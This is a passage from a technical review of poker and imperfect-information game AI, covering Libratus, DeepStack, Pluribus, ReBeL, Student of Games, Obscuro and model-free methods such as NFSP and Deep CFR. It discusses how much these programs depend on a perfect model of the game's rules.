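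Libratus solved this game with a sampling version of CFR. In each simulated hand, it tried every action for one player and sampled the cards and the other player's actions. It then updated the first player's regrets, and the players swapped roles for the next hand. Later in the run, it skipped most actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times as fast.

Grouping hands in this way discards some details of earlier cards. The simplified game therefore lacks perfect recall, and the usual proof that CFR approaches equilibrium no longer applies. This mattered less because Libratus used the blueprint's strategy for the last two rounds only to estimate how much each hand was worth, never to choose its actions.

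### Searching from the third betting round

When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus built a more detailed version of the rest of the game, with more bet sizes and no card groups, and solved it to the end. It did this earlier if the players could make no more bets.

The first search in each hand was unsafe, meaning it assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in their supplement that a safe search at this point would have required storing a value for every situation at the start of the third round, making the blueprint take up about 50 times as much space. In medium-sized experiments, the unsafe method had usually produced strategies with low exploitability.

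After that, Libratus solved a new gadget game every time the opponent bet or raised, which is called *nested* subgame solving. Each new game included the exact size of the bet, so Libratus did not have to treat a bet of $150 as $100 or $200. The payoffs for staying out came from the program's previous solution, plus any gift the opponent must have made to reach the subgame with a particular hand. For example, a player with a seven and a two of different suits should usually have folded at once, so Libratus could let that hand do a little better in the subgame and play better against hands the opponent was more likely to have.

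Libratus estimated the staying-out payoffs because using the opponent's best-response values tended to make play too cautious. Using estimates weakens the guarantee, since the search could then make Libratus more exploitable than the blueprint. But if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available without changing the rest of the blueprint.

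Brown and Sandholm tested nested solving in a small form of poker in which the opponent could make a bet that was missing from the program's simplified game. Rounding the bet to a nearby size gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/hand, compared with 119 for safe nested solving. They also played Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the main computer poker competition in 2016. Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand when it used only its blueprint, but won by 63 ± 28 when it also used search. Almost all of its advantage therefore came from search.

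### Overnight repairs

In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded most unfamiliar bets to the nearest size in its blueprint. Its human opponents worked together to look for sizes it handled badly.

The third module responded to this. Each day of the match, it recorded which bet sizes the professionals used most in the first betting round and how far these were from sizes in the blueprint. It usually picked three of these sizes, computed a strategy for the play that followed each one, and added the results to the blueprint if they were ready by morning.

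This is the closest either program came to learning from experience, but the experience only determined which calculations to run. The new strategies came from CFR and the rules of poker. Libratus didn't use the cards its opponents had held, although both sides received a record of every hand each evening, including hands that players had folded. It also mostly avoided trying to exploit the professionals' habits, because doing so could have exposed its own weaknesses.

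### Which steps use which part of the model

A perfect model of poker includes the probability of each deal, the legal actions, the result of each action or card, the payoffs at showdown, and the 1,326 possible private hands.

| Step | Parts of the model it uses |
|---|---|
| **DeepStack** | |
| Set the starting range and values | all five, since the program solves a reduced game from the deal |
| Build the tree | legal actions, transitions |
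| Run CFR in the tree | list of hands; showdown payoffs for every pair of hands when the tree reaches the end |
| Query the network at the edge | transitions and probabilities for the next public cards; list of hands |
| Update after its own action | list of hands |
| Update after a public card | list of hands, to remove those that contain the card |
| Update after the opponent's action | only the new public position |
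| Generate and solve training positions | all five |
| **Libratus** | |
| Compute the blueprint | sampled deals, legal actions, transitions, showdown payoffs; list of hands for grouping |
| Search during play | all five |
| Repair the blueprint | the same parts as the blueprint, for one new bet size at a time |

Computing the blueprint requires the least from the model. The program samples a deal and then returns to the same positions to try other actions, so a resettable simulator would be enough for everything except sorting the hands into groups.

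Search during play requires more from the model, because both programs evaluate all the private cards each player could hold at once. A program could replace some of these calculations with samples, but it would still have to start in the middle of a hand, with private cards drawn from the two players' ranges. A simulator that can only run whole episodes from the beginning cannot do that.

### Poker-specific knowledge

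Both programs also relied on choices that go beyond the rules of poker:

- DeepStack's 1,000 groups of hands came from a clustering method that compared hand-made measures of strength. Libratus used a similar kind of grouping for its blueprint.
- DeepStack's makers chose its bet sizes: half the pot, the pot, twice the pot and all-in. Most of Libratus's were sizes that strong programs had favoured in past competitions, though an algorithm chose some of those early in the hand.
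- The pot sizes in DeepStack's training positions followed a distribution that resembled hands played by older programs.
- The method for generating random ranges assumed that hands of similar strength belong together.

The choice of bet sizes affected DeepStack's accuracy considerably. Moravčík and colleagues tested how accurately it valued hands in the final betting round when its search allowed only one bet size besides all-in. The total error was 26 mbb/hand with a pot-sized bet, 58 with a half-pot bet and 65 with a bet of twice the pot.

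Brown and Sandholm nevertheless write that Libratus's techniques "do not use expert domain knowledge or human data". This fairly describes the algorithms, which would run on other games, but the bet sizes came from studying poker programs. Srinivasan and colleagues' complaint about poker-specific knowledge is therefore justified, but it is less fundamental than their complaint about the model. Groups of hands and short lists of bets mainly save computing time, so a program on a faster computer could use fewer of these shortcuts, but it would still need the rules.

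### The matches against professionals

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 November to 12 December 2016 | 11 to 30 January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all heads-up specialists |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Win rate (mbb/hand) | 492 in chips, 486 after adjusting for luck | 147 |
| Error | 95% interval of ±220 in chips, ±40 after adjusting | p = 0.0002 |
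| Method of reducing luck | AIVAT | duplicate hands; averaging over the remaining cards after an all-in |

AIVAT, a method of removing luck from poker results, also uses the perfect model. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that AIVAT compares what happened at each random event with the average of what could have happened. Suppose a program estimates that it will win 300 chips if the next card is a heart and lose 100 if it is not. Hearts come up a quarter of the time, so the average is zero, and if a heart comes, AIVAT subtracts 300 chips from the result. The correction is zero on average even if the program's estimates are wrong, so it does not favour either side. AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, but not to the humans', because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

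The AIVAT adjustment can be large. The professional who did best against DeepStack finished 515 mbb/hand ahead in chips, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead by 70 ± 119 mbb/hand. DeepStack beat the other ten players who completed the full 3,000 hands by statistically significant margins.

The professionals in the Libratus match were split into two pairs. When one member of a pair was dealt a hand against Libratus, Libratus was dealt the same hand against the other member, so neither side could have better cards overall. Brown and Sandholm do not give a numerical margin of error, but their p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly ±80 mbb/hand if the hands are treated as independent.

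Libratus's win is stronger evidence than DeepStack's that a program had overtaken the best humans, and DeepStack's higher win rate does not show that it was the better program. DeepStack's opponents were not heads-up specialists, and only 11 of the 33 finished their matches. Two of those 11 lost more than 1,000 mbb/hand after adjusting for luck, when folding every hand would have lost them only 750. DeepStack's opponents competed for three prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Libratus's opponents shared $200,000, chose their own hours, and could study the day's hands each evening with any software they liked.

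### What the programs cost to run

DeepStack did most of its computing before it played. Solving the 10 million positions for its first network took more than 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core hours (hours of running one processor core). The flop positions took another half a year on a graphics processor. During matches, the program ran on a single gaming graphics card and took an average of three seconds per action.

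Libratus ran on a supercomputer. The supplement to the main paper gives a total of about 12 million core hours, including 3 million for the blueprints, 1.5 million for search during the match and 1.5 million for repairs, with much of the rest used for experiments. *Libratus*, a short conference paper by Brown and Sandholm, gives a total of 25 million. The larger figure apparently includes idle cores, since the program used only 14 of the 28 cores on each machine. Each game against a professional used 50 machines, and the match needed enough machines to run eight games at once.

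### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019) extended the approach to six-player no-limit hold'em with Pluribus. With so many players, searching to the end of the hand often takes too much computation, and so does training networks like DeepStack's. When Pluribus stops a search early, it lets each remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. An unbalanced plan then scores poorly in the search, because an opponent can switch to a strategy that exploits it. Like its predecessors, Pluribus uses the rules of poker to compute a blueprint and to search, and it tracks the probability of all 1,326 hands for every player. But CFR isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium with more than two players, and Pluribus uses a form of unsafe search, so the evidence that it plays well comes from its results. In 10,000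 hands at tables with five professionals, drawn from a group of 13, it won 48 mbb/hand after AIVAT, with a standard error of 25. That is significant in Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test (p = 0.028), though a two-sided 95% interval would just include zero. In another 10,000 hands, in which one of two professionals faced five copies of the program, Pluribus won 32 mbb/hand with a standard error of 15. Its blueprint took only 12,400 core hours to compute, or about $144 of rented computing at 2019 prices.

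## What does reliance on a perfect model rule out?

A game-playing method can be general because the same algorithm plays many games once someone supplies the rules of each, or because it learns to act in environments whose rules nobody has supplied. In games without hidden information, AlphaZero achieved the first kind of generality. It mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm, but used the rules to look ahead. Its successor MuZero achieved the second by learning a model of each game from play and searching with that model, as Kubíček and Lisý recount.

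When Srinivasan and colleagues raised their objection to DeepStack and Libratus in 2018, both programs had played only poker, so it was unclear whether programs of this kind could be general even in the weaker sense. ReBeL and a program called Student of Games have since shown that they can be.

### How ReBeL trains

ReBeL searches over public belief states, which combine the public information with a range for each player. Brown and colleagues train its value network by having the program play against itself:

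1. The program starts from the opening belief state and builds a tree of the next few actions. In poker, the tree ends where the betting round ends.
2. It runs CFR on the tree. In every iteration, the network estimates what each private hand is worth at the edge of the tree, given the ranges that the current strategies produce.
3. It averages the values of the starting position over all the iterations and stores them as a training example.
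4. It picks one iteration at random, follows that iteration's strategies to the edge of the tree, and starts the next search there. One player acts at random a quarter of the time, so that training also covers positions that good players avoid.
5. It repeats this until the game ends, then begins a new game.

The network's first estimates are useless. But searches near the end of the game reach real payoffs, so the network can learn to value the last positions first, and those estimates then help it learn earlier ones. The random choice in step 4 matters because ReBeL's network, like DeepStack's, also has to be accurate for the strange ranges that CFR's early iterations produce. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an idealized network and unlimited training, the error for any belief state that can come up in play is at most C/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations per search and C depends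 on the game.

DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated positions, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. They compared random training with self-play in a version of hold'em in which both players check or call through the first two betting rounds. With a network trained by self-play, ReBeL matched the exploitability that CFR reaches after about 125 iterations on the whole game, while a network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. This doesn't show that DeepStack's training was poor, because DeepStack grouped similar hands and generated its ranges by a method designed to make them realistic.

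ReBeL learns from self-play, but its training examples are values that CFR computes for every private hand at once, not the results of the individual hands it plays. It therefore needs a perfect model throughout training.

### How Student of Games trains

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that plays games with and without hidden information. Its search starts with a small tree and alternates between improving the strategies on that tree with CFR and expanding it. To expand the tree, the program draws a hidden state from the ranges, plays forward until it leaves the tree, and adds the new positions. Half the time it picks actions from the CFR strategy, and half the time it uses a formula that favours actions that look good or that it has rarely tried. In chess and Go it adds only the most promising next move. In poker it adds every available action,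 since a good strategy may need to mix several.

During training, the program plays against itself and runs this search before each move. It trains its network to prefer actions according to the strategies the search finds. To train the network's values, it saves some of the belief states for which the search needed an estimate, and a separate process solves them with a fresh search. These extra searches also need estimates, and a few of the belief states involved are saved to be solved in the same way. In Go, the researchers switched this process off and trained the values on the results of finished games.

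Unlike ReBeL, Student of Games uses a gadget game each time it searches, so it can search for longer in a real game than it did in training without losing its theoretical guarantee. It also handles games with hidden moves, such as Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive, Mr X, around London. They see whether he takes a taxi, bus or underground train, but see where he is only in certain rounds. DeepStack could always find the current public state in its previous search tree, because everyone sees every bet. In Scotland Yard that state may be missing from the tree, so Student of Games goes back to the nearest earlier state it searched and works forward from there.

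### What each new game required

| Program and game | Supplied in addition to the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReBeL, hold'em | a short list of bet sizes; networks with six hidden layers | beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb/hand |
| ReBeL, Liar's Dice | a network with two hidden layers; search two actions deep | 8 to 15 times as exploitable as CFR run on the whole game |
| Student of Games, chess | 119 grids describing the board and recent moves | 172 rating points below AlphaZero |
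| Student of Games, Go | 17 grids describing the board and recent moves | 1,169 rating points below AlphaZero |
| Student of Games, hold'em | a few betting options, with a randomly chosen bet size | won 434 mbb/hand against a program that looks for weaknesses |
| Student of Games, Scotland Yard | a list of 199 places where Mr X could be | won 55% of games against the previous best program |

Kim had lost less to Libratus than any of the other three professionals. He played 7,500 hands against ReBeL, and the standard error of the result is 69 mbb/hand, so ReBeL's win is statistically significant but its size is uncertain. In Liar's Dice, players bid on how many dice show a given face. The comparison covers three versions small enough for CFR to run on the whole game, but ReBeL is meant for games where that is impossible.

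ReBeL needed much less poker knowledge than DeepStack or Libratus. It never groups hands, uses one value network for all stages of the game, and has no precomputed values for hands in which both players are all-in. Its makers still chose its bet sizes from conventional poker wisdom, leaving eight or nine actions at each decision. They varied the bet sizes slightly in training, along with the number of chips each player held, so ReBeL can play with stacks of different sizes without retraining. They released their code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, partly because this flexibility would make the poker version useful for cheating.

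Schmid and colleagues also made many choices for each game. They list nineteen training settings with separate values for chess, Go, Scotland Yard and hold'em. They used one network design for chess and Go and another for Scotland Yard and hold'em. In hold'em, they cut as many as 20,000 possible actions to a handful. These choices don't tell the program how to play well, but an engineer adding a fifth game would have to do more than write down its rules.

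Generality also reduced playing strength. At equal numbers of simulations in chess, Student of Games would score about 27% against AlphaZero, judging by their rating gap. In Go, it won only 2 of 400 games, even though AlphaZero used half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. In Scotland Yard, by contrast, Student of Games used 400 simulations per search and beat an opponent that used 10 million.

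Relying on a perfect model therefore does not tie a program to poker, but it does require known rules. Both programs must also enumerate hidden states, handle few actions, and have guarantees that cover only two players. These three limits do not come from relying on a perfect model, although people often list them with the need for known rules.

### Unknown rules and probabilities

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all use the rules to build the search tree and to update the ranges, so a mistake in the rules affects both.

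Suppose someone has slipped a second King into the deck in Kuhn poker. Player 1 holds the Queen, checks and faces a bet. Player 2 still bets every King and a third of the Jacks. With the normal deck, the probability of a King after the bet would be 3/4, and calling and folding would both lose 1 chip on average. With the extra card, player 2 was twice as likely to be dealt a King as a Jack, so the probability of a King is now 6/7, and calling loses an average of 10/7 chips. A program that searches using the normal deck still rates the two actions as equally good, and loses an average of 3/7 of a chip more when it calls than when it folds. More computing time would not fix this, because the program would still be solving a game with the wrong deck.

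A model-free learner would lose more by calling with the Queen than by folding, so it would start to call less often without ever learning about the extra King. A program could also estimate the odds by counting cards at showdown, but then it would be learning its model.

Brown and colleagues also assume that the rules are *common knowledge*, meaning that all players know them, know that the others know them, and so on. This causes no problems in poker, but in a negotiation, one side may not know what the other can do or how much it values each outcome. Game theorists can treat these unknowns as hidden cards, but someone must then specify how likely each card is.

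### Too many hidden states

Heads-up hold'em hides little compared with some other games:

| Game | Hidden possibilities |
|---|---|
| Heads-up hold'em | about 1.6 million pairs of private hands |
| Fog of War chess | up to 10^18 positions in the set that a complete search must cover |
| Large versions of Goofspiel | over 10^18 consistent states at some decisions |
| Stratego | over 10^33 arrangements of pieces |

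Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid secretly for prizes. Storing one four-byte number for each of 10^18 states would take four million terabytes. Neither ReBeL nor Student of Games could handle a game that large, because both list every information set a player might be in.

A large raw count doesn't always rule out search. A dealer can give private hands to six hold'em players in about 1.5 × 10^18 ways, yet Pluribus searched that game successfully. Poker hands are almost independent, since one player's cards tell you little about another's except which cards are missing. A program can therefore keep a separate list of 1,326 probabilities for each player and correct for the fact that two players can't hold the same card. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, write that Pluribus would not have been feasible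 without such poker-specific shortcuts. The possible positions in chess with hidden pieces don't split as neatly into nearly independent parts.

All four games have short, exact rules. The need for a complete list of hidden states comes from the search method, and a different search method can do without one.

### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Nobody announces check, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's king.

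A player's own uncertainty in this game is often manageable. Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million. It is harder to account for what the opponent might believe, what the opponent might think Obscuro believes, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions after two moves by each side that look unrelated, but nine steps of such reasoning connect them. A search over the whole public state, like DeepStack's, would have to include both.

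Obscuro instead stops this reasoning after three steps. Before each move, it draws at most a few hundred positions at random from its list and adds them to the tree left over from its previous search. It then discards any position in the old tree if Obscuro knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position is not the real one. In Kuhn poker this test would remove nothing, because three steps of such reasoning reach all six deals. In Fog of War chess, where the chain can run much longer, three steps leave out most of the set.

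Obscuro then searches much as Student of Games does, alternating between running a fast variant of CFR and adding positions to the tree. It estimates the value of each new position with Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess, which evaluates the position as though both players could see the whole board. When its time is up, it chooses at random among at most three of the moves that its strategy favours.

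Discarding positions has a theoretical price. Some of them might affect the right decision, so Obscuro has no general guarantee of approaching equilibrium. Its results are nevertheless strong:

- Against the previous best program, it scored 85.1% over 1,000 games.
- Against human players with ratings from 1450 to 2006, it won 97 games and lost 3. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games because of disconnections, players who left early and players who lost on purpose.
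- Against the top-ranked player, rated 2318, it won 16 games and lost 4 (p = 0.0118).

Stockfish contributes much of this strength. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced it with a crude formula that counts pieces and visible squares, the normal version won 81.9% of the points against the weakened one. The weakened version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so the search itself was an improvement. But Srinivasan and colleagues' complaint about game-specific knowledge applies more to Obscuro than to ReBeL.

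Obscuro uses the exact rules of chess throughout, including to work out which positions are possible. It needs a perfect model as much as DeepStack does, but it never lists the 10^18 positions. It does have to list every position consistent with its own observations, which would be infeasible at the start of a game of Stratego. Kubíček and Lisý add that even the reduced set of states would be too large in their Goofspiel games. Schmid and colleagues had suggested training a network to sample likely hidden states instead. Ataraxos later did this in Stratego, still with an exact simulator.

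### Large and continuous choices

A hold'em player can choose among as many as 20,000 actions, and in an auction or a price negotiation the options may form a continuous range. Search trees grow quickly with the number of options. Two successive decisions can be played in 16 ways if each offers four actions, and in 400 million ways if each offers 20,000. CFR also keeps a running total of regret for each action, which is impossible if the actions cannot be listed.

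An exact model of these choices is easy to write, because a bet of any size adds that many chips to the pot. The model also helps when an opponent bets an amount that is not in ReBeL's tree, because the program adds the bet and uses the rules to work out what can follow.

Kubíček and Lisý's program learns its model, but they still name large and continuous sets of actions, such as bet sizes in poker, as a remaining bottleneck. Reliance on a perfect model therefore doesn't cause this difficulty. Model-free learning doesn't automatically solve it either. Researchers have used policy-gradient methods, which adjust a strategy directly towards actions that earn more, to control robots with continuous movements. But the versions that Srinivasan and colleagues propose for games add up a term for every available action, so they need a finite list.

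### More than two players

ReBeL's theory covers only two-player zero-sum games, where every public belief state has a single value. Schmid and colleagues call the equilibrium guarantee "less meaningful" in games with more players and do not consider those games.

The same theoretical difficulties apply to model-free learners. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that with three or more players, it is less clear what an equilibrium guarantees, and finding one is hard. But they note that regret-based methods have still produced competition-winning strategies in such games.

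Programs with exact rules have done well there too. Pluribus won at six-player poker. Sokota and colleagues built versions of Ataraxos that set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. These programs' strategies have not been proven safe, but relying on a perfect model does not prevent them from playing these games.

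### Model-free agents need simulators too

A strong reply to the 2018 claim is that the rules of a game are usually known, and model-free agents nearly always train in software that follows those rules exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues' own agents learned by playing simulated poker against themselves. Someone had to program the deck, the betting and the payoffs, as they did for DeepStack.

The more a method relies on experience, the more it needs a fast simulator. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent learned from wins and losses alone, using a plain policy-gradient method. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all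 ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder. The researchers also released a simulator for the game that produces more than 40 million frames per second on a single graphics processor. Ataraxos also learned its Stratego strategy in a purpose-built simulator, which performs millions of updates per second.

Learning without a perfect model is not much of an advantage in a game like poker. Anyone who can write an exact simulator has already written down most of what a search program needs. Not using those rules for look-ahead may make an algorithm simpler or less computationally demanding, but it doesn't make the algorithm applicable to more games.

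The reply is weaker when a program can play a game but cannot inspect or reset it. Kubíček and Lisý give the example of a commercial video game whose source code is secret. A model-free agent could learn by playing complete games, but a search program would have no rules to search with. They also mention online platforms with so many games that programming a model of each would cost too much, and games whose rules keep changing during development. In these cases the 2018 objection matters in practice, unless a program can learn the model or write it automatically.

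Sometimes there is no simulator at all. Zhang and Sandholm name negotiation, business, finance and defence as real settings with hidden information. A perfect model of a negotiation would have to include what the other side wants and will accept, which is often what a negotiator is trying to find out. Without a simulator, a program can neither search with a perfect model nor learn by playing against copies of itself. Sokota and colleagues say their method is practical only for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

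A model-free agent could still learn from real encounters, but it would learn slowly and its mistakes would have real consequences. Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals in 20 days. At that pace, a million hands would take five and a half months, and the opponents would adapt during that time. None of the model-free agents described here learned this way.

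## How can a program learn poker from experience alone?

The simplest way to learn poker from self-play is to estimate what each action earns and take the best one. After each action, *Q-learning* moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward plus the estimated value of the best action at the next decision. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which store the estimates in a neural network, reached human level in most of a set of Atari video games by 2015.

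In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) tested DQN in Leduc poker with twelve combinations of settings, and even the best produced a highly exploitable strategy. Leduc poker has six cards: two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one private card and bets, then one public card appears and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the public one wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. One reason DQN did badly is that it always takes the action it rates highest, so it cannot bluff one time in three. But its average behaviour over the whole of training did not approach equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver's explanation is that each copy plays only the actions it currently rates highest, so successive hands in the training data are alike and cover few situations.

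### Neural fictitious self-play

Their alternative builds on *fictitious play*, a method from 1951 in which each player keeps choosing a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In the modified Matching Pennies, the players would jump between always choosing Heads and always choosing Tails, but their average strategies would converge to the equilibrium of two-thirds Heads. Average strategies under fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

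Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates this with two networks for each player. The first uses Q-learning to find a best response to the other players. The second imitates the average of the player's own past best responses, and this average is the strategy that should approach equilibrium. Each network learns from its own memory:

- The best-response network's memory holds the player's most recent experience, and new entries overwrite the oldest. It had room for 200,000 steps of play in Leduc poker and 600,000 in limit hold'em.
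- The average network's memory holds actions that the player took while using its best response, with room for 2 million in Leduc and 30 million in limit hold'em. In Leduc, the program replaced entries by *reservoir sampling*, which gives every past action the same chance of being in the memory, however old it is.

Before each hand, a player picks the best-response network with probability 0.1 or the average network with probability 0.9, and uses it for the whole hand. Players mostly use the average network because a best response should answer the opponent's average strategy, but if they always did, nobody would produce new best responses to add to the average. When Heinrich and Silver raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, progress stalled. When they kept only recent actions in the second memory, the strategy got worse instead of better.

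In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. An exact version of fictitious play, which uses the rules to compute its best responses, typically needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to reach the same exploitability.

For limit hold'em, the networks received the cards and the betting as a list of 288 numbers, without any grouping of hands. NFSP then played the three best programs from the 2014 computer poker competition:

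| Opponent | NFSP's win rate (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

Heinrich and Silver call this competitive with superhuman programs. The losses are small for a program that began with no knowledge of poker, but the version that played these matches always took the action to which its average network gave the highest probability. A player who never mixes actions is usually easy to exploit, and matches against three fixed programs would not reveal that weakness. The average strategy, which is the one fictitious play's theory covers, lost around 50 mbb/hand to SmooCT during training. Researchers with access to the rules were well ahead by then, having used CFR to essentially solve limit hold'em in 2015.

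### How an action's value relates to its regret

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for a method that needs neither a separate average strategy nor large memories. They started from *actor-critic* methods, which also use two networks. The actor gives the probability of each action. The critic estimates q(I, a), the average result of taking action *a* at information set *I* and following the current strategy afterwards. The actor then shifts towards actions with a positive *advantage*, meaning those that do better than the current strategy:

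A(I, a) = q(I, a) − Σ σ(I, b) · q(I, b)

CFR's regret is also a comparison with the current strategy, but it uses counterfactual values. To see how the two are related, consider which hands the critic learns from. It sees only hands that have reached *I*, so it weights each history *h* by its probability given that *I* has come up:

Pr(h | I) = πᵢ(h) · π₋ᵢ(h) / Σ πᵢ(h′) · π₋ᵢ(h′)

Here πᵢ(h) is the probability that the player's own actions lead to *h*, π₋ᵢ(h) is the contribution of chance and the opponent, and the sum runs over all histories in *I*. With perfect recall, the player has seen and done the same things in all of these histories. πᵢ is therefore the same for each of them and cancels out, which leaves

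q(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a) / Σ π₋ᵢ(h) = v(I, a) / B(I)

The numerator is the counterfactual value from CFR. The denominator B(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent would allow the player to reach *I* if the player tried to get there. Every action's value is divided by the same B(I), so an action's advantage is its regret divided by B(I).

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the King, has checked, and faces a bet. Player 2 bets a third of the time with the Jack and never with the Queen. The deal of King against Jack has probability 1/6, so B(I) is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Calling wins 2 chips and folding loses 1, so if player 1 currently calls half the time, the strategy earns 0.5 chips on average. The advantage of calling is 1.5 chips, and the regret for calling is 1.5 × 1/18 = 1/12.

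Dividing by B(I) doesn't affect regret matching in a single iteration, because it scales every action's regret by the same factor. It does matter over several iterations, because B(I) depends on how the opponent plays. If player 2 always bets with a Jack in one iteration and does so only a tenth of the time in another, CFR gives the first iteration ten times as much weight, while a program that simply adds up advantages weights both equally.

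### Regret policy gradients and their results

The paper proposes three ways to update the actor:

- *Q-based policy gradient* (QPG) raises or lowers the probability of each action according to its advantage.
- *Regret policy gradient* (RPG) changes the strategy so as to reduce the sum of the positive advantages.
- *Regret matching policy gradient* (RMPG) works like QPG but ignores actions with negative advantages.

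An appendix shows that RPG's update equals QPG's update multiplied by the number of actions with a positive advantage. With only two actions, as in Kuhn poker, at most one can have a positive advantage, so the two updates are identical.

Srinivasan and colleagues trained agents by self-play in Kuhn and Leduc poker with three new methods, QPG, RPG and RMPG, using networks with two layers of 128 units. They updated the critic 128 times for each update of the actor, because results vary so much from hand to hand. They report that the agents approached equilibrium at rates similar to or better than NFSP's. In two-player Leduc, NFSP improved faster at first, but the new methods caught up, though RMPG seemed to level off. All three converged much faster than A2C, a standard actor-critic method. They also tested the agents against fixed opponents that used the average strategy from 500 iterations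 of CFR. QPG and RPG won more than A2C and, in the long run, more than NFSP.

These results are for the agents' current strategies, which is somewhat surprising. In the paper's analysis of ordinary Matching Pennies, the current strategies circle the equilibrium and only their average converges. The poker agents received a bonus for playing unpredictably, and their learning rates shrank over time, which may have damped the circling. Later policy-gradient methods deliberately use this kind of regularization.

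The paper's theoretical guarantees are weaker than it first stated. The original version had two theorems for strategies stored in a table, with exact gradients. Under these theorems, regret after K iterations grows no faster than √K, so average regret shrinks to zero. The corrected version adds a term to the bound that can grow in proportion to K, and states that none of the variants is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium.

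The mistake was to assume that a small weighted sum of regrets implies a small unweighted sum. A policy gradient controls only the weighted sum. In the first theorem the weight is the player's own probability of reaching the information set, and in the second it is 1/B(I). Suppose an action's regret alternates between +1 with weight 1 and −1/2 with weight 2. The weighted total returns to zero every two iterations, while the true total rises by 1/2. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proof but kept running into a counterexample of this general kind, and they do not know how often such sequences occur in practice. Their paper, which criticized DeepStack and Libratus for needing a model, therefore has good results in two tiny games but no guarantee to match CFR's.

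### CFR from single plays

CFR can also learn from complete plays. In *outcome sampling*, each player takes one action at each decision, the hand runs to its end, and the program updates regrets only for the decisions that came up. Actions the program rarely samples would otherwise count too little, so it divides each result by the probability of its own sampled actions.

Suppose player 1 has the King again and the program samples each of player 1's actions with probability 1/2. If player 1 checks, faces a bet, calls and wins 2 chips, player 1's two choices had a combined probability of 1/4, so the program divides the 2 chips by 1/4 and records 8. With chance and player 2's choices included, such a hand comes up once in 72 plays. The average over all plays is therefore 8/72 = 1/9, which is exactly the counterfactual value of calling.

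The estimates are correct on average, but they vary widely in longer games. If a player makes ten decisions and samples each action with probability 1/2, the program multiplies the result by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A line of play worth 1 chip is then estimated at 1,024 chips in about one of every 1,024 attempts and at zero in the rest. The standard deviation is about 32 chips, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of a chip takes about 100,000 attempts.

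Neural networks have trouble learning from such data. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to compare their agents with a version of CFR that combined outcome sampling and neural networks, but dropped the comparison because they could not get stable results.

### Deep CFR tries every action

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by using more of the simulator. Its program, Deep CFR, updates one player at a time. It samples the cards and the opponent's actions, but it tries every action at each of that player's own decisions, returning to the same position each time. When the player holds the King and faces a bet, Deep CFR follows both the call and the fold, finds that they are worth 2 and −1, and gets an advantage of 1.5 for calling without dividing by anything.

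Each iteration has three steps:

1. The program runs a fixed number of these partial searches, typically 10,000, and stores the advantages it finds in a memory of up to 40 million entries.
2. It trains a new network from scratch to predict the average stored advantage of each action at each information set.
3. It applies regret matching to the network's predictions to get the strategy for the next iteration.

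This also weights each iteration correctly. The program tries all of the player's own actions, so it reaches an information set with probability B(I). An iteration in which the opponent makes that information set ten times as likely therefore contributes ten times as many entries, which makes the average stored advantage proportional to CFR's total regret. A second network learns the average strategy, as in NFSP.

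Brown and colleagues compared Deep CFR with NFSP in flop hold'em, a form of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has more than a billion information sets. With the same network design, Deep CFR was less exploitable, at 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) compared with 47 for NFSP. In full limit hold'em, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 ± 2 mbb/hand. It also played against strategies that ordinary CFR had computed after sorting hands into groups. Deep CFR beat the version with 3.3 million groups by 6 mbb/hand, but lost by 6 to the version with 33 million and by 11 to the version with 330 million.

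Deep CFR therefore largely addresses the 2018 complaint about poker-specific knowledge, since it does not use hand-made groups of cards. However, it needs a simulator that can be reset, so the complaint about the model still applies.

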